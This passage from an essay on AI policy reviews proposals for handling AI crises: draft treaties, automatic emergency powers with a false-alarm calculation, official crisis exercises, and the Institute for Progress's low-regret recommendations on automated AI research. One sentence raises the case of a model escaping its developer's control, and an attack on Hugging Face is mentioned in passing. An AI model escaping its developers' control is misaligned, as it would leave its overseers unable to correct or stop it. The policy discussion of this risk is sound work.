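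The United States and China may refuse even to draft such a text. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that governments can take part in drafting without promising to sign, and that some bodies need no new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This seems right for finance, but no comparable body exists to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control.

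They also want each government to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and contact other governments, subject to the courts and strict transparency. Automatic triggers would spare officials an argument during a crisis, but they would also go off by mistake. Suppose that two of 100 worrying incidents in a year are real emergencies. A trigger that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly reacts to 5% of the others would go off about seven times, with about five false alarms. Automatic powers should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, and anything as drastic as closing a data centre should need a separate decision.

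A plan also needs supporters in office. Before the invasion of Iraq, the State Department ran a large project on how to govern the country afterwards, and the officials in charge of the occupation largely ignored it. The same could happen to a carefully drafted AI treaty if only academics and campaigners have read it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that officials rehearse crises in exercises, which would at least familiarise them with the options.

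The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, looks for measures that would be useful even if no crisis comes. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, focus on the risk that AI research becomes fully automated. A measure qualifies if it:

- targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
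- costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
- does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- does not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

Their recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, ways to verify agreements, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. They ask companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and they want Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. One bill on incident reporting dates from June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It was one existing plan that did suit the danger, and Congress could have voted on it that summer.

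Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They want the government to set thresholds for dangerous automation in advance, in case slowing down proves necessary. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They worry that without such preparation, public anger will lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. The governor-elect of Texas has already called for a pause on new data centre projects until the state adopts stronger regulations.
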